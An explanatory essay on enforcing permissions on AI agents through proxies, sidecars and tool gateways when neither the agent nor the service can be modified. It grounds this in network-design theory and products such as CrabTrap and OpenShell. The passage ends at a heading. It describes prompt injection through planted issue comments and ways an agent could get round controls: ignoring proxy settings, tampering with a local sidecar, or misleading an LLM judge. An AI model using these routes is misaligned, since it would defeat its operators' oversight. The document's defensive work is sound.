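# Controlling AI agents from the network path when endpoints cannot be modified

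## What controlling an agent from the network means

Controlling an AI agent from the network means checking its requests on their way to the services it uses and blocking those its operator has not permitted. This requires no changes to the agent or the services. Companies have long controlled their employees' web browsing this way, with firewalls and proxies. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, argue that the network is the natural place to control agents too, although many engineers interpret the end-to-end argument, an older principle of network design, as a reason not to control them there.

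An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools and services in a loop. The model itself only produces text. When that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next step. Some tools, such as one that edits a local file, run entirely on the agent's own machine, so there is no network request to check. Tools that send mail or change shared records mostly have to contact a remote service.

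### From a tool call to a request

An agent might help maintain a software project on GitLab, a service where programmers store their code and discuss faults in it. Each fault or proposal has its own discussion page, called an "issue". The agent's operator wants it to read and comment on issues, but it must not delete the project or add a deploy key (a login key that gives its holder access to the project's code).

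Suppose the model calls a tool to comment on issue 11 of project 5. The agent's software looks up the service's host name to get an IP address and opens a connection to that address, normally on port 443. It sets up an encrypted session with TLS (Transport Layer Security), during which the service presents a certificate for its name, and then sends the request. Under *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines web requests, a request has a method, a target, and optionally header fields and content. The method is a verb such as GET, POST or DELETE, and the target is the address of the thing acted on. The content, which programmers usually call the body, holds the text of the comment in this example. One header carries the agent's access token, a long string that a program presents in place of a password. The service replies with a status code and usually some content, which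 becomes part of what the model reads next.

The documentation of GitLab gives the path for comments, which it calls notes, and GitLab's *Deploy keys API* gives the one for keys. With the common prefix left off, the four actions look like this:

| Action | Method | Path | Operator's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the comments on an issue | GET | `/projects/5/issues/11/notes` | allow |
| Comment on the issue | POST | `/projects/5/issues/11/notes` | allow |
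| Add a deploy key | POST | `/projects/5/deploy_keys` | refuse |
| Delete the project | DELETE | `/projects/5` | refuse |

All four requests go to the same host with the same token. TLS hides the method and path of each request from any device along the way that cannot decrypt the session.

Many agents reach services like GitLab through a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling external tools. The tool server then makes its own request to GitLab, so one action produces two requests in different formats, and a check can be applied to either. In the sample call published with the July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent sends a POST to `/mcp`, the same path for every tool, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. The new version also requires the method and tool name in two headers, so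 that an intermediary can make decisions based on them without parsing the body, but the arguments remain there.

### Prompt injection

On many projects, any registered user can comment on an issue, so a stranger can write a comment addressed to the agent instead of the maintainers. This is prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The model receives its operator's instructions and the fetched comment as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) says that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

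If an operator writes in the agent's prompt that it must never add a deploy key, that instruction competes with the planted text in the same run. Tran and colleagues object to all defences of this type because they rely on the agent to restrain itself. A fixed rule on the network path does not depend on what the model has read. It blocks a POST to `deploy_keys` whether the cause is an attack, a misreading or a muddled instruction from the user. The last two also matter, since agents can disclose information in the wrong setting, or do more than the user asked, with no attacker involved.

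### Endpoints that cannot be modified

An endpoint is either end of a communication, which here means the agent's own software or the service it calls. The service is the obvious place to enforce the rule about deploy keys, because GitLab's own code determines what each request does. Whether it can enforce the rule depends on the permissions it attaches to its tokens. According to GitLab's *Access token scopes*, a personal token with the scope `api` grants complete read and write access through the API, across every group and project available to the user. The narrower scope `read_api` would not let an agent comment. No listed scope allows comments but forbids deploy keys, so an operator who wants the agent to comment has to give it a token that permits all four actions.

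GitLab has since introduced narrower tokens, and its *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens*, updated in August 2026, announces that they are ready for production use. According to GitLab's *Fine-grained personal access tokens*, each token covers a set of resources and, for each resource, generally grants the right to create, read, update or delete. That should be enough to set separate permissions for comments and keys. Where a service offers such tokens, they are the better tool, because the service checks every request that uses the token, whatever route the request took. However, existing broad tokens keep working by default. On GitLab's public website, the owner of a top-level group can bar them from that group's projects after a set date. Where a company runs its own copy of GitLab, an administrator can stop users from creating or renewing broad tokens,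 but those already issued work until they expire. Other services still offer only credentials that grant full access, and customers who want narrower ones depend on the service to build them.

A company may also be unable to modify an old internal system, even though it owns it. For example, the team that wrote a stock database may be gone, leaving nobody in the company who knows what a change to its login code would break.

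The agent is often a closed product. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. All five were closed-source, so the researchers could test how the permission settings behaved but could not inspect how the products represented them. Most asked the user to approve actions, and some of these offered an AI reviewer as an alternative. ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a remote browser, had no way to set permissions for that browser. A customer who wants a stricter rule cannot add it inside such a product.

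### Three positions for an enforcement point

When neither the agent nor the service can be modified, control has to happen on the network path between them. *Middleboxes* (Carpenter and Brim, 2002) defines a middlebox as any intermediary device that does something other than a router's standard work of forwarding packets. It need not be a separate physical box, and it is never the final endpoint of the conversation. An enforcement point is the place on the path where a request is allowed, changed or refused. It can be beside the agent, in the middle of the path, or in front of the service, and the choice matters mainly because a different party controls each location.

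Whoever runs the agent controls the network position beside it, and usually puts a forward proxy there to carry the agent's outgoing requests. Engineers call the proxy a sidecar if it runs as a companion process to a single agent. Tran and colleagues propose giving every agent a sidecar that gets its rules from a central system the agents cannot reach. A proxy this close can identify which agent sent a request, and perhaps for which task. But the client normally chooses a proxy through its own configuration, as Fielding notes, so an agent able to change its settings could stop using the proxy. The agent's machine or the surrounding network therefore has to block every other way out.

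The network's owner, typically a company's IT department, controls the middle of the path. It can use firewalls and interception proxies, which redirect outgoing traffic without the client having chosen them. One such device can cover every agent in the building, including those that employees installed without telling anyone. It also receives traffic from browsers, phones and printers, so the agents' traffic has to be identified. Fielding notes that such intermediaries are indistinguishable from an attacker on the path at the protocol level. Encryption that stops an attacker therefore tends to stop the company's own filter too, unless the company has configured the agent's machine to allow filtering.

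The service's owner controls the position in front of the service. A reverse proxy placed there receives every caller's requests before the service does, wherever the caller runs. Companies often put one in front of a system they cannot alter, and Fielding lists wrapping legacy services among the common uses. The proxy may have little besides the token to identify the caller, so an agent that uses an employee's token looks much like the employee.

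In the GitLab case, a company's options depend on who runs GitLab and who runs the agent. GitLab sells its software as a public website and as a copy that customers run themselves. A company with its own copy can use any of the three positions. A company that uses the public website cannot place a control in front of it, so it has to place one beside the agent or on its own network. If the agent is also a hosted product whose browser runs on the maker's machines, the browser's requests do not cross the company's network, and the company cannot use any of the three positions.

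A tool gateway, an intermediary that understands structured tool calls, can combine two positions. *Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway that agents connect to as if it were the tool server, and that passes approved calls on to the real servers. According to the paper, the design requires no modification of agents or servers. However, the servers must accept connections only from the gateway's identity, because otherwise an agent could connect to them directly. Someone with authority over the servers must configure this, so the no-modification claim holds for a company's own tool servers but is much harder to extend to a third party's.

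### Six kinds of permission

What an enforcement point can do depends as much on the rule as on its position in the network. Permissions differ in what a device must observe to enforce them, and six kinds range roughly from easy to hard to enforce.

The easiest rule is an egress allowlist, which names the only destinations that outgoing traffic may reach. A device can often apply it from the address or host name alone. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that only some of the agents it reviewed had even basic network filtering. An allowlist stops the GitLab agent from sending code to an unknown server, but it can't block forbidden actions involving deploy keys, because they go to the same host as the permitted ones.

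A rule about the operation can distinguish commenting from adding a key, but it must check the path as well as the method, since both are POST requests. A workable rule lists the permitted pairs of method and path and refuses everything else. A proposal on GitLab's tracker, *Granular permissions for Personal Access Tokens*, described tokens with an allowlist in this form, and a proxy can apply such a list without waiting for GitLab. GitHub's *Endpoints available for fine grained personal access tokens* lists GitHub's operations in the same way. Such a list can't distinguish operations in GitLab's GraphQL interface, where every request goes to one path and the operation is named in the body, so the proxy must either read bodies or block that interface.

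Arguments are the details of an operation. Suppose the operator now allows the agent to add deploy keys, but only read-only ones. In GitLab's API, the `can_push` field in the request body determines whether a key's holder may change the code, so the enforcement point has to parse the body and interpret that field. General-purpose proxies mostly do not do this. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) observes that the widely used proxy Envoy bases its decisions on fixed header fields, while the content that matters for an agent's request may be in the body.

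Limiting how often an agent may act requires looking at many requests together. Five hundred comments on an issue are vandalism, even if each one is as acceptable as a single helpful comment and would pass any test applied to it alone. HTTP is stateless, meaning that each request can be understood on its own, so the enforcement point has to attribute each request to the right agent and keep the count itself. *Mandato* includes quota counters for this. The ranking is approximate, partly because a crude limit on connections can be simpler than parsing a message body.

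The fifth kind, which data may flow where, is even harder. If an operator allows an agent to read confidential issues in one project and comment on public issues in another, the agent can combine the two permitted operations to leak confidential text. The model may also reword the text so that a search for matching strings would miss it. Tran and colleagues concede that fixed connectivity rules can keep an agent from an unapproved destination but not from oversharing with an approved one. They propose attaching labels to data and checking the sender, recipient, task and labels at every hop. This requires someone to assign the labels correctly, and the labels must stay with the data as it passes through the model.

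The purpose of a request is the hardest thing to judge from the network. A maintainer might ask the agent to post a comment telling users to install a certain update, and a planted text might ask for the same comment. The agent's requests can be byte-for-byte identical in both cases. Because an ordinary request has no field for its reason, the semantic gap, which is the difference between what a rule is about and what a device observes, is widest here. In a design by Tran and colleagues, an agent starts with no access and receives a permission for each task that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. A trusted authority issues these permissions so that the agent cannot write its own. Tran and colleagues leave how specific the permissions should be as an open research question.

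## The design argument: which functions belong at the ends of a network

Since the early 1980s, network engineers have argued about which functions belong in a network and which belong in the computers attached to it. The usual starting point is the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) presented in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They observed that a network cannot perform some functions "completely and correctly" without the knowledge and help of the applications at its ends. The network can at most supply an incomplete version of these functions, which may improve performance. If controlling an agent's actions is such a function, a proxy between the agent and GitLab can help but cannot provide full control on its own.

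### Careful file transfer

The main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file from disk and passes it to the network software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where another program reassembles the file and writes it to disk. Damage can happen at every step. A disk may return wrong data, a program may make a mistake while copying, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

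The network can protect its own step with checksums, which are short numbers computed from the data that almost certainly change if the data changes. Checking each packet and resending the bad ones corrects damage on the wire but doesn't address the other threats. Saltzer and colleagues therefore have the program on B read the finished file back from its disk, compute a checksum of the whole file, and send it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. This final check catches damage from any step, so a careful program needs it however reliable the network is.

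An incident at M.I.T. showed the danger of relying on the network's check alone. Gateways verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time the fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printed listings.

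Help from the network can still make transfers much faster. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in a hundred. If each packet travels as one message, a file of 100 packets arrives whole with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 packets the probability is about 0.004%, so a program that could only resend the whole file would need some 23,000 attempts on average. Modest retransmission inside the network fixes this, and it need not be perfect because the check at the endpoint catches whatever it misses.

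The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, notified a sender when it had delivered a message to the target computer. This was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the target had acted on the message. Only the target application could confirm that. A proxy's log has the same weakness. It shows that the proxy forwarded a request and what GitLab replied, but it contains no independent evidence of what GitLab did.

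In 1984, Saltzer and colleagues already thought a network could help contain a misbehaving program, a problem close to controlling agents. They wanted applications to encrypt their own data, but accepted that a network might also encrypt all traffic automatically so that such a program could not deliberately expose information outside the system. They treated this as a separate requirement from checking a user's right to specific data.

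### Ends that do not trust each other

The file transfer works because the users at both ends want the copy to succeed. In 2001, Blumenthal and Clark's *Rethinking the design of the Internet* described how far the Internet had moved from that situation. Users received spam and attacks from other endpoints, and employers and governments wanted to intervene in communication between willing parties. If the ends cannot be trusted, a trustworthy network seems to need more mechanisms in the middle. Blumenthal and Clark did not think this refuted the end-to-end argument. They wrote that the argument does not apply to requirements that only the network can meet.

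They also distinguished devices "in" the network, meaning the routers that everyone depends on, from services attached to it. A company's proxy is an attached service. If it fails, that company's agents stop working but the rest of the Internet keeps running, so the traditional worry about burdening the core of the network mostly doesn't apply here.

According to Blumenthal and Clark, data must pass through any control point in the network, and the control point must be able to inspect enough of that data to make a decision. Companies can usually meet the first condition because they have only a few links to the outside, but encryption can prevent them from meeting the second by hiding the data.

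Clark and Blumenthal later restated the argument in terms of trust in *The end-to-end argument and application design*. They place a function wherever an application can be trusted to perform it reliably, and they let the principals, the people or organisations whose purposes the communication serves, judge where that is. In one example, a woman in St. Louis has a file copied from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. The two computers are the ends of the transfer, but she is the principal and they act for her. In another, people let a mail provider filter their messages for spam and viruses. The provider can compare mail sent to many recipients and stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable machine. Clark and Blumenthal treat the recipient and the mail server the recipient trusts as parts of the same end.

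In the GitLab example the principal is the agent's operator. The agent works for the operator much as the San Francisco computer works for the woman in St. Louis, except that a stranger's comment can redirect the agent. A proxy run by the operator is within the operator's trust boundary. Putting the check in the proxy moves it from a less trustworthy part of the operator's end to a more trustworthy part, so on this reading a forward proxy is hardly in the middle of the network. Clark and Blumenthal call it mandatory delegation when an employer imposes such a service, and an agent's operator would also want the delegation to be mandatory.

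### Middleboxes by invitation

In *Middleboxes No Longer Considered Harmful*, Walfish, Stribling and colleagues (2004) blamed the Internet's design rather than middleboxes. They accepted the standard complaints that firewalls inspect packets addressed to somebody else and tend to block whatever they do not recognise, which can hold back new protocols. But they expected demand for such devices to last, partly because even sophisticated users struggle to secure their own computers.

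They proposed explicit delegation. Each host would have a permanent identifier, and its owner could publish an instruction to send packets for that identifier to a chosen intermediary first. A sender would look up the identifier, find the intermediary's address, and send the packets there. A firewall would then process only traffic addressed to it, and an owner who disliked its rules could choose another. Walfish and colleagues considered this compatible with the end-to-end argument because the hosts, or their administrators, decide which intermediaries to use.

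The words "or their administrators" are very important for agents, because the operator has to choose the intermediary and leave the agent no alternative. This usually means putting a device on the physical path. Walfish and colleagues also allowed for this case, since some security functions, such as protection against traffic floods, require a box that traffic cannot avoid.

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the Internet's technical design, has published two statements on the subject. In the earlier one, *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*, Kempf and Austein (2004) called the loss of trust between users perhaps the most important change in the Internet over fifteen years. They accepted services inside the network, provided that the endpoints explicitly know about and take part in them where the service needs this to work properly. They also wanted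 to protect innovation, which is easier at the endpoints because anyone can publish new software for them, while a service that requires changes in the network needs the agreement of many separate administrators.

The later statement, *Blocking and Filtering Considerations* (Barnes, 2016), is more sceptical. It recommends filtering at an endpoint whenever possible, because an endpoint can see the whole application and block narrowly. Blocking in the network works only if all the relevant traffic reaches the blocking device and its operator has a separate way to deal with encrypted tunnels. Company networks meet these conditions more easily than most, because they may have few exits and the company can configure its computers to trust a proxy. Barnes concedes that users who do not want endpoint filtering can turn it off, which is its main weakness. The server is an exception, and Barnes considers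 disabling a service there the best way to block it.

*An End to the Middle* (2009) goes further and proposes removing middleboxes altogether. It relies on trusted computing, cheap hardware that can confirm which software a device is running, so that administrators no longer have to treat endpoints as untrusted. This would help less with agents than with ordinary computers, because an agent running unaltered software can still follow instructions planted in a comment. Confirming the software would help more if that software included a checker outside the model's control, but adding one would mean modifying the endpoint.

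### The case for controlling agents in the network

Tran and colleagues think the end-to-end argument supports network control of agents. They treat it as a test of whether an endpoint can do a job completely, and they take the agent to be the relevant endpoint for controlling outgoing requests. An agent that attackers can manipulate is poorly suited to preventing its own leaks, because it would have to enforce the rules on itself. A control outside the agent can observe every outgoing flow, and in their view it "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere".

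Tran and colleagues support this with earlier systems for enforcing permissions in networks. SANE (2006) was a design for company networks in which a central server made every access decision from rules such as "host A can reach service B". The switches needed little trust because they only enforced the server's decisions. Ethane (2007) extended the idea with a central controller that managed simple switches across the whole network. It became the basis for software-defined networking, in which central software controls the switches. Tran and colleagues take from Ethane the principle that a network policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point.

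Other precedents come from research on unwanted traffic, such as floods meant to overwhelm a server. Off by Default (2005) blocked all communication unless a policy explicitly allowed it. SIFF (2004) and the traffic validation architecture, TVA (2005), used capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens of permission. In TVA, a sender asks the receiver for a capability and then attaches it to its traffic. Devices along the path discard traffic that lacks one.

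These systems are good evidence that a network can carry out access decisions, but weaker evidence that it can make the decisions an agent's operator needs. A rule such as "host A can reach service B" is no finer than an egress allowlist, so it cannot stop an agent that is allowed to comment from adding deploy keys. In TVA, the receiver grants permission because it knows whether it wants the traffic, and the network only enforces that decision. An unmodified GitLab issues no such capabilities, so in the design for agents a policy authority on the operator's side has to issue them without GitLab's involvement. Tran and colleagues recognise part of this difference, noting that the older systems protected bandwidth, whereas theirs has to protect private information.

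The paper acknowledges other limits. Its design applies fixed rules to clear cases and passes the rest to a "semantic engine", which considers the user's intent, the current task and the sensitivity of the data. An attacker could get a harmful request approved by manipulating the context that the agent supplies. The design cannot control what an outside service does with data after receiving it. Checking what an agent receives is harder than checking what it sends, because a malicious sender can avoid any channel the sidecar can inspect. Fixed rules also work poorly for agents that start sub-agents or call new tools while running. The paper presents a reference design and reports no tests of it.

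### The service's end

Tran and colleagues are right about the agent's end of the GitLab connection. The model that reads strangers' comments would also have to check whether its next request was legitimate, and a comment that corrupted the request could corrupt the check too.

When one end of a request is unfit to do a job, a proxy cannot always do all of it instead, because it may lack information held at the other end. Saltzer and colleagues warned that applying their argument requires care in identifying the ends, which here depend on how the operator defines the job. A proxy that carries all the traffic can stop the agent from sending code to unknown servers, because that rule depends only on the destination. The proxy cannot by itself stop strangers from gaining access to the project, because only GitLab's own code determines which requests have that effect.

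To the proxy, a request for the comments on issue 11 looks the same whether the issue is public or confidential. GitLab stores the confidentiality setting in its database, and a maintainer can change it between requests. Posting a comment can also do more than add text, because GitLab interprets certain lines as commands, which it calls quick actions. One of these closes the issue. A request that the proxy classifies as commenting can therefore do something that the operator meant to reserve for people.

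The operator could program the proxy to handle such cases, for example by looking up an issue's status before allowing a request or searching comments for commands. But each addition copies a piece of GitLab's behaviour into the proxy, and the copy may go out of date when GitLab releases a new version. A list of permitted methods and paths limits the damage but offers no protection when GitLab changes what a permitted path does. The general reason, according to Saltzer and colleagues, is that a lower layer "may not have as much information as the higher levels".

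### What partial enforcement is worth

An operator can accept this argument and still want the proxy. Where GitLab offers only a broad token, the proxy's incomplete check is the only one available, and a rule that blocks requests to `deploy_keys` is easy to add. When an agent does something unwanted because it misread something or its instructions were unclear, nobody is looking for gaps in the rule, so covering the usual way of doing it should prevent most such accidents.

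The end-to-end argument allows the network to help with a function that belongs at the endpoints, but controlling an agent differs from transferring a file. In a file transfer, the receiving endpoint can detect errors the network missed and have the file sent again. When an agent holds a token with broad permissions, there is no such check behind the proxy to catch what it misses, and retrying cannot undo a code leak.

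Retries make an unreliable network usable for copying files, but they also help an attacker get past a filter that judges the content of requests. If the filter misses one harmful request in a hundred, and an attacker tries 100 variants with independent chances of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fixed rule on method and path gives the same result every time for the requests it covers, so retrying them does not help. The attacker would have to find a request that the rule does not cover.

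A less obvious risk of a proxy is that people may rely on it and neglect better controls. In the case of the faulty gateway at M.I.T., programmers left out their own check because they believed the network had already done it. A company with a proxy could make a similar mistake by keeping its broad tokens after GitLab has introduced narrower ones. The proxy is most useful where the service offers no better control. Elsewhere it is useful as a second layer, as long as the company also uses the service's own controls.

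### Reference monitors

How much a partial check achieves depends on how well its builders isolate it and close off other routes. Computer security has had a standard for this since the early 1970s called the reference monitor, a component that allows or denies each attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Every access must go through it (complete mediation), and the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

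On a network, complete mediation depends largely on whether every request passes through the proxy. A proxy cannot control local actions such as file edits. A proxy beside the agent can also miss remote actions, because if the agent discloses a token with broad permissions, someone else can use it from another machine without going through the proxy. A reverse proxy in front of GitLab would intercept those requests, if the company can install one.

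A monitor is harder to tamper with when it runs on a separate machine from the agent, as a proxy can. An agent that can run commands on its own machine may be able to alter a sidecar there. The monitor's inputs also need protection, because an agent can change the semantic engine's decision by misdescribing its task, without touching the engine's code.

Simple rules are preferable because they are easier to verify. A person can read a short list of permitted methods and paths and compare it with what the operator wanted, although the proxy software that applies the list is much larger. There is no comparable way to verify a language model that judges intent. Tran and colleagues criticise other defences for leaving such judgements to a model, yet their own central system distributes a list of approved models for semantic evaluation. Their design therefore apparently gives up some certainty,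 its main attraction, in hard cases.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of mechanisms, including firewalls, that watch a program's steps and stop it before it violates a policy. Even a perfect monitor of this kind cannot enforce some policies, because it can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

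Schneider represents a run of the program as a sequence of steps, σ, and a policy as a condition on the set of all the runs the program could produce. A monitor can enforce the policy only if there is a test *p* on individual runs that meets these conditions:

- The program satisfies the policy exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every run σ, so each run passes or fails by itself.
- If *p* is false for an opening sequence τ, it is false for every run that begins with τ. Later good behaviour cannot make up for a violation.
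- If *p* is false for a run, it is already false for some finite opening part of that run, so the violation occurs at a definite point.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for enforcement, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the bad thing. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping a program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

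A monitor may take earlier steps into account, and Basin (2012) gives history-based access control as an example of an enforceable policy. Schneider's example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this policy needs only two states. In the first it permits everything, and when the program first reads a file, it switches to the second, where it blocks outgoing messages.

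The six kinds of permission an operator might want compare as follows:

| Permission | Safety property? | What the enforcement point needs |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Yes | The address or host name of each connection |
| Operation | Yes | The method and path, and a list that matches what the service does |
| Arguments | Yes | A readable body, and the service's interpretation of each field |
| Frequency | Yes | A count for each agent, covering every route its requests take |
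| Data flow | No, but a stricter rule can be | A record of what the agent has read |
| Purpose | Only with an observable substitute | A trustworthy statement of the task |

A monitor can enforce a limit of twenty comments an hour, even though the rule mentions time, because it can refuse the twenty-first comment. The table's "yes" answers hold only if the formal rule matches the operator's intention. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages has to cover every way the system can send one, including obscure ways. GitLab's quick actions pose the same problem, because a rule against closing issues has to cover comments that close them.

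Operators can divide enforcement among several monitors, because a request that must pass all of them has to satisfy all their policies. For example, a forward proxy might restrict destinations while a reverse proxy restricts operations. But no combination of monitors can make an agent act. Schneider describes a monitor that, once a customer has paid, stops the seller from doing anything except delivering the goods. The seller can still avoid delivering them by doing nothing. Similarly, a proxy can refuse an agent's requests, but it cannot enforce an instruction to report every security fault to the maintainers.

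A rule about data flow does not meet the condition that each run must pass or fail by itself. Whether a confidential issue influenced a public comment depends on what the agent would have written if the issue had been different, and a single run does not show that. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, adapted from Schneider's example, that blocks all public comments once the agent has read anything confidential. This prevents leaks through comments but also blocks harmless comments. Operators could block fewer harmless comments by starting a fresh agent for each task, as long as the new agent inherits no memory from the old one.

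Purpose is similarly hard to determine, because the agent's request alone doesn't show whether it came from a planted instruction or a maintainer's. Even if a proxy also read GitLab's replies, which contain the planted text, it would have to determine whether that text caused the comment. That again depends on what the agent would have done without it. With the permissions for individual tasks that Tran and colleagues propose, a monitor can instead check whether a current permission covers the request. The authority that issued the permission is then responsible for whether it matches what the maintainer wanted.

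## How proxies and gateways check an agent's requests

The agent controls that companies built in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how much of a request they interpret. The simplest controls check where a connection is going. Others read the web request inside the connection, or the tool call inside that request. Some also hold the agent's credentials, so a request that bypasses them reaches the service without those credentials.

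For the GitLab agent, an operator could write this policy, in which the star stands for any issue number and the paths again leave off the common prefix:

```
allow   model.example.com    any request
allow   gitlab.example.com   GET    /projects/5/issues/*/notes
allow   gitlab.example.com   POST   /projects/5/issues/*/notes
refuse  everything else
```

The agent needs the first line to reach its own model. The last line blocks requests involving deploy keys or deletion without naming them, as well as any operation GitLab later adds under a new path.

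### Checking the destination

Destination control blocks all outgoing connections except those to a few approved destinations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies it in a reference architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The agent may contact only a tool gateway, the model's provider, and the DNS server that turns host names into addresses. The isolated sandboxes where the agent runs code it has written normally get no outside access.

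These rules have to use host names, because the IP addresses of cloud services change. Kubernetes' standard network policies work with IP addresses, so operators need an extension to filter by host name. Microsoft sells one as a paid add-on and warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second for each pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. Google includes the feature but accepts at most 50 IP addresses per host name. Amazon's own network policies don't support host names, so its customers have to install other software or force traffic through a proxy.

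The AI company Reflection built a more elaborate version to train Beam, a model whose weights it has published. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one training run produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, far too many for people to approve requests individually. Reflection wanted the agents to be able to install software and use services. It also wanted to stop them from harming outside systems, whether by their behaviour or by the sheer number of requests, and from using the internet to cheat on their tasks. Each connection goes through these steps:

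1. A component attached to the sandbox receives every packet the sandbox sends. It has its own network software, so it ends the sandbox's connection instead of passing the packets on.
2. The component checks the destination, the protocol, the related DNS lookup and, where necessary, the server's identity in TLS. If the policy forbids the connection, the component drops or rejects it as an ordinary network would.
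3. If the policy allows the connection, the component opens a new one through a tunnel to an egress service that the whole cluster of machines shares. The tunnel also carries the sandbox's identity and information about its policy.
4. The egress service routes the request, answers from a stored copy if it can, and logs the request under that sandbox's identity.

An agent cannot escape this control by ignoring a proxy setting, because its packets never reach the outside network directly. The policy can also redirect a request instead of refusing it. For example, when an agent requests a software package from a public registry, the system can supply it from an internal mirror or a chosen snapshot of the registry. Reflection publishes no figures on how many harmful requests the system stopped.

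Destination control alone enforces only the host names in the GitLab policy, so it allows all four of the agent's requests. It also can't stop confidential text from going to the model's provider, which receives everything the model reads. Podala Narasimha lists this among the architecture's remaining risks and relies on contracts and on keeping sensitive data away from the model.

### Checking the request

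A proxy has to read requests that TLS encrypts to enforce the methods and paths in the policy. It usually decrypts them through TLS interception, using a certificate that the agent's machine has been set up to trust. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, routes traffic through such a proxy because installing a package and leaking data can both appear as connections to port 443.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox system for agents, uses rules much like those in the GitLab policy. Its default policy lets an agent read from GitHub but not write to it. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to push a file to a repository. The proxy blocks the request and logs its method, its path and the rule that blocked it. The user then gives the log entry to a second coding agent outside the sandbox, which drafts a more permissive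 policy. The user reviews the draft and loads it without restarting the sandbox.

The tutorial's policy shows why the HTTP method alone is a poor guide to what a request does. The version-control program git uses POST both to fetch code and to push it, so a rule that refused every POST would stop the agent from downloading a project. OpenShell distinguishes the two by path, since fetches go to `git-upload-pack` and pushes to `git-receive-pack`. GitHub's GraphQL operations all share one path, so the proxy reads the request body and matches the operation's name. The sample policy allows all GraphQL queries, but the only changes it allows are creating an issue, updating an issue and adding a comment.

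The same policy is much looser about GitHub's ordinary web interface, where it allows every method on every path under the repository, including the path for deploy keys. This suits the tutorial's goal of giving an agent full access to one repository, but an operator who copied the policy for an agent that should only comment would grant far too much access.

Writing a rule for every legitimate request takes a lot of work, and an agent's requests are harder to predict than an ordinary program's. Brex, which sells company payment cards and expense software, therefore combined fixed rules with a language model in its open-source proxy, CrabTrap. *CrabTrap* (Franceschi, 2026) describes how Brex uses the proxy with agents that run on the open-source program OpenClaw and hold real credentials.

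The CrabTrap proxy first compares a request's URL, and optionally its method, with fixed rules. This takes microseconds, and a rule that refuses a request overrides any that allow it. If no rule matches, CrabTrap sends the request to a language model, the judge, along with a policy for that agent written in plain English. The judge returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The agent's traffic reaches CrabTrap because settings on the agent's machine name it as the proxy. Firewall rules that block direct connections are optional, but without them a program that ignores the proxy settings can bypass both the fixed rules and the judge.

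An attacker may be able to influence the request that the judge reads, so Brex's CrabTrap puts the method, URL, headers and body into separate fields of a structured object and escapes any characters that could end a field early. It includes at most 4 KB of headers in the judge's input, with security-relevant ones first, so that junk headers cannot push out the policy. It cuts bodies at 16 KB and notes the cut in the input. For multipart requests, such as file uploads, the judge gets a summary of each part.

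The escaping stops text in a request from breaking out of its field, but the judge still reads that text, and a language model can follow an instruction in a quoted field. Franceschi's claim that the escaping prevents prompt injection through URLs, headers and bodies is therefore too strong. Because of the size limits, the judge also decides on long requests without seeing all of them. An operator could tell the judge to refuse any request that CrabTrap had shortened, but this would block legitimate large uploads.

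Brex also uses a language model to write the policies. A policy builder samples an agent's past requests and drafts a policy that fits them. Before the policy goes live, CrabTrap can replay old requests against it and list the decisions that would change. Franceschi reports that a few days of traffic were enough to produce policies that agreed with human judgement on "the vast majority" of requests held back for testing, but gives no percentage. If those requests came from the agents' normal work, as seems likely, the result shows mainly that the policies rarely obstruct that work. It is little evidence of how well they stop attacks, because attacks would be rare in such traffic.

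A policy drafted from an agent's past requests may also approve requests the agent should not make. Brex did not notice that its agents were making many useless requests until CrabTrap logged them, and it then removed some of the agents' tools in response. Someone therefore has to decide which of the observed requests to allow.

In one production use, CrabTrap called the judge on fewer than 3% of requests, because Brex had turned the most frequent patterns into fixed rules. Franceschi presents this as evidence that the judge adds little delay. But fixed rules alone decided all the other requests, and those rules don't examine the request body. In the GitLab policy, the line that allows comments would be a fixed rule, so the judge would never check a comment that closes an issue through one of GitLab's quick actions. The operator could delete that line to send every comment to the judge, but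 this would add delay and cause some wrong decisions.

### Checking the tool call

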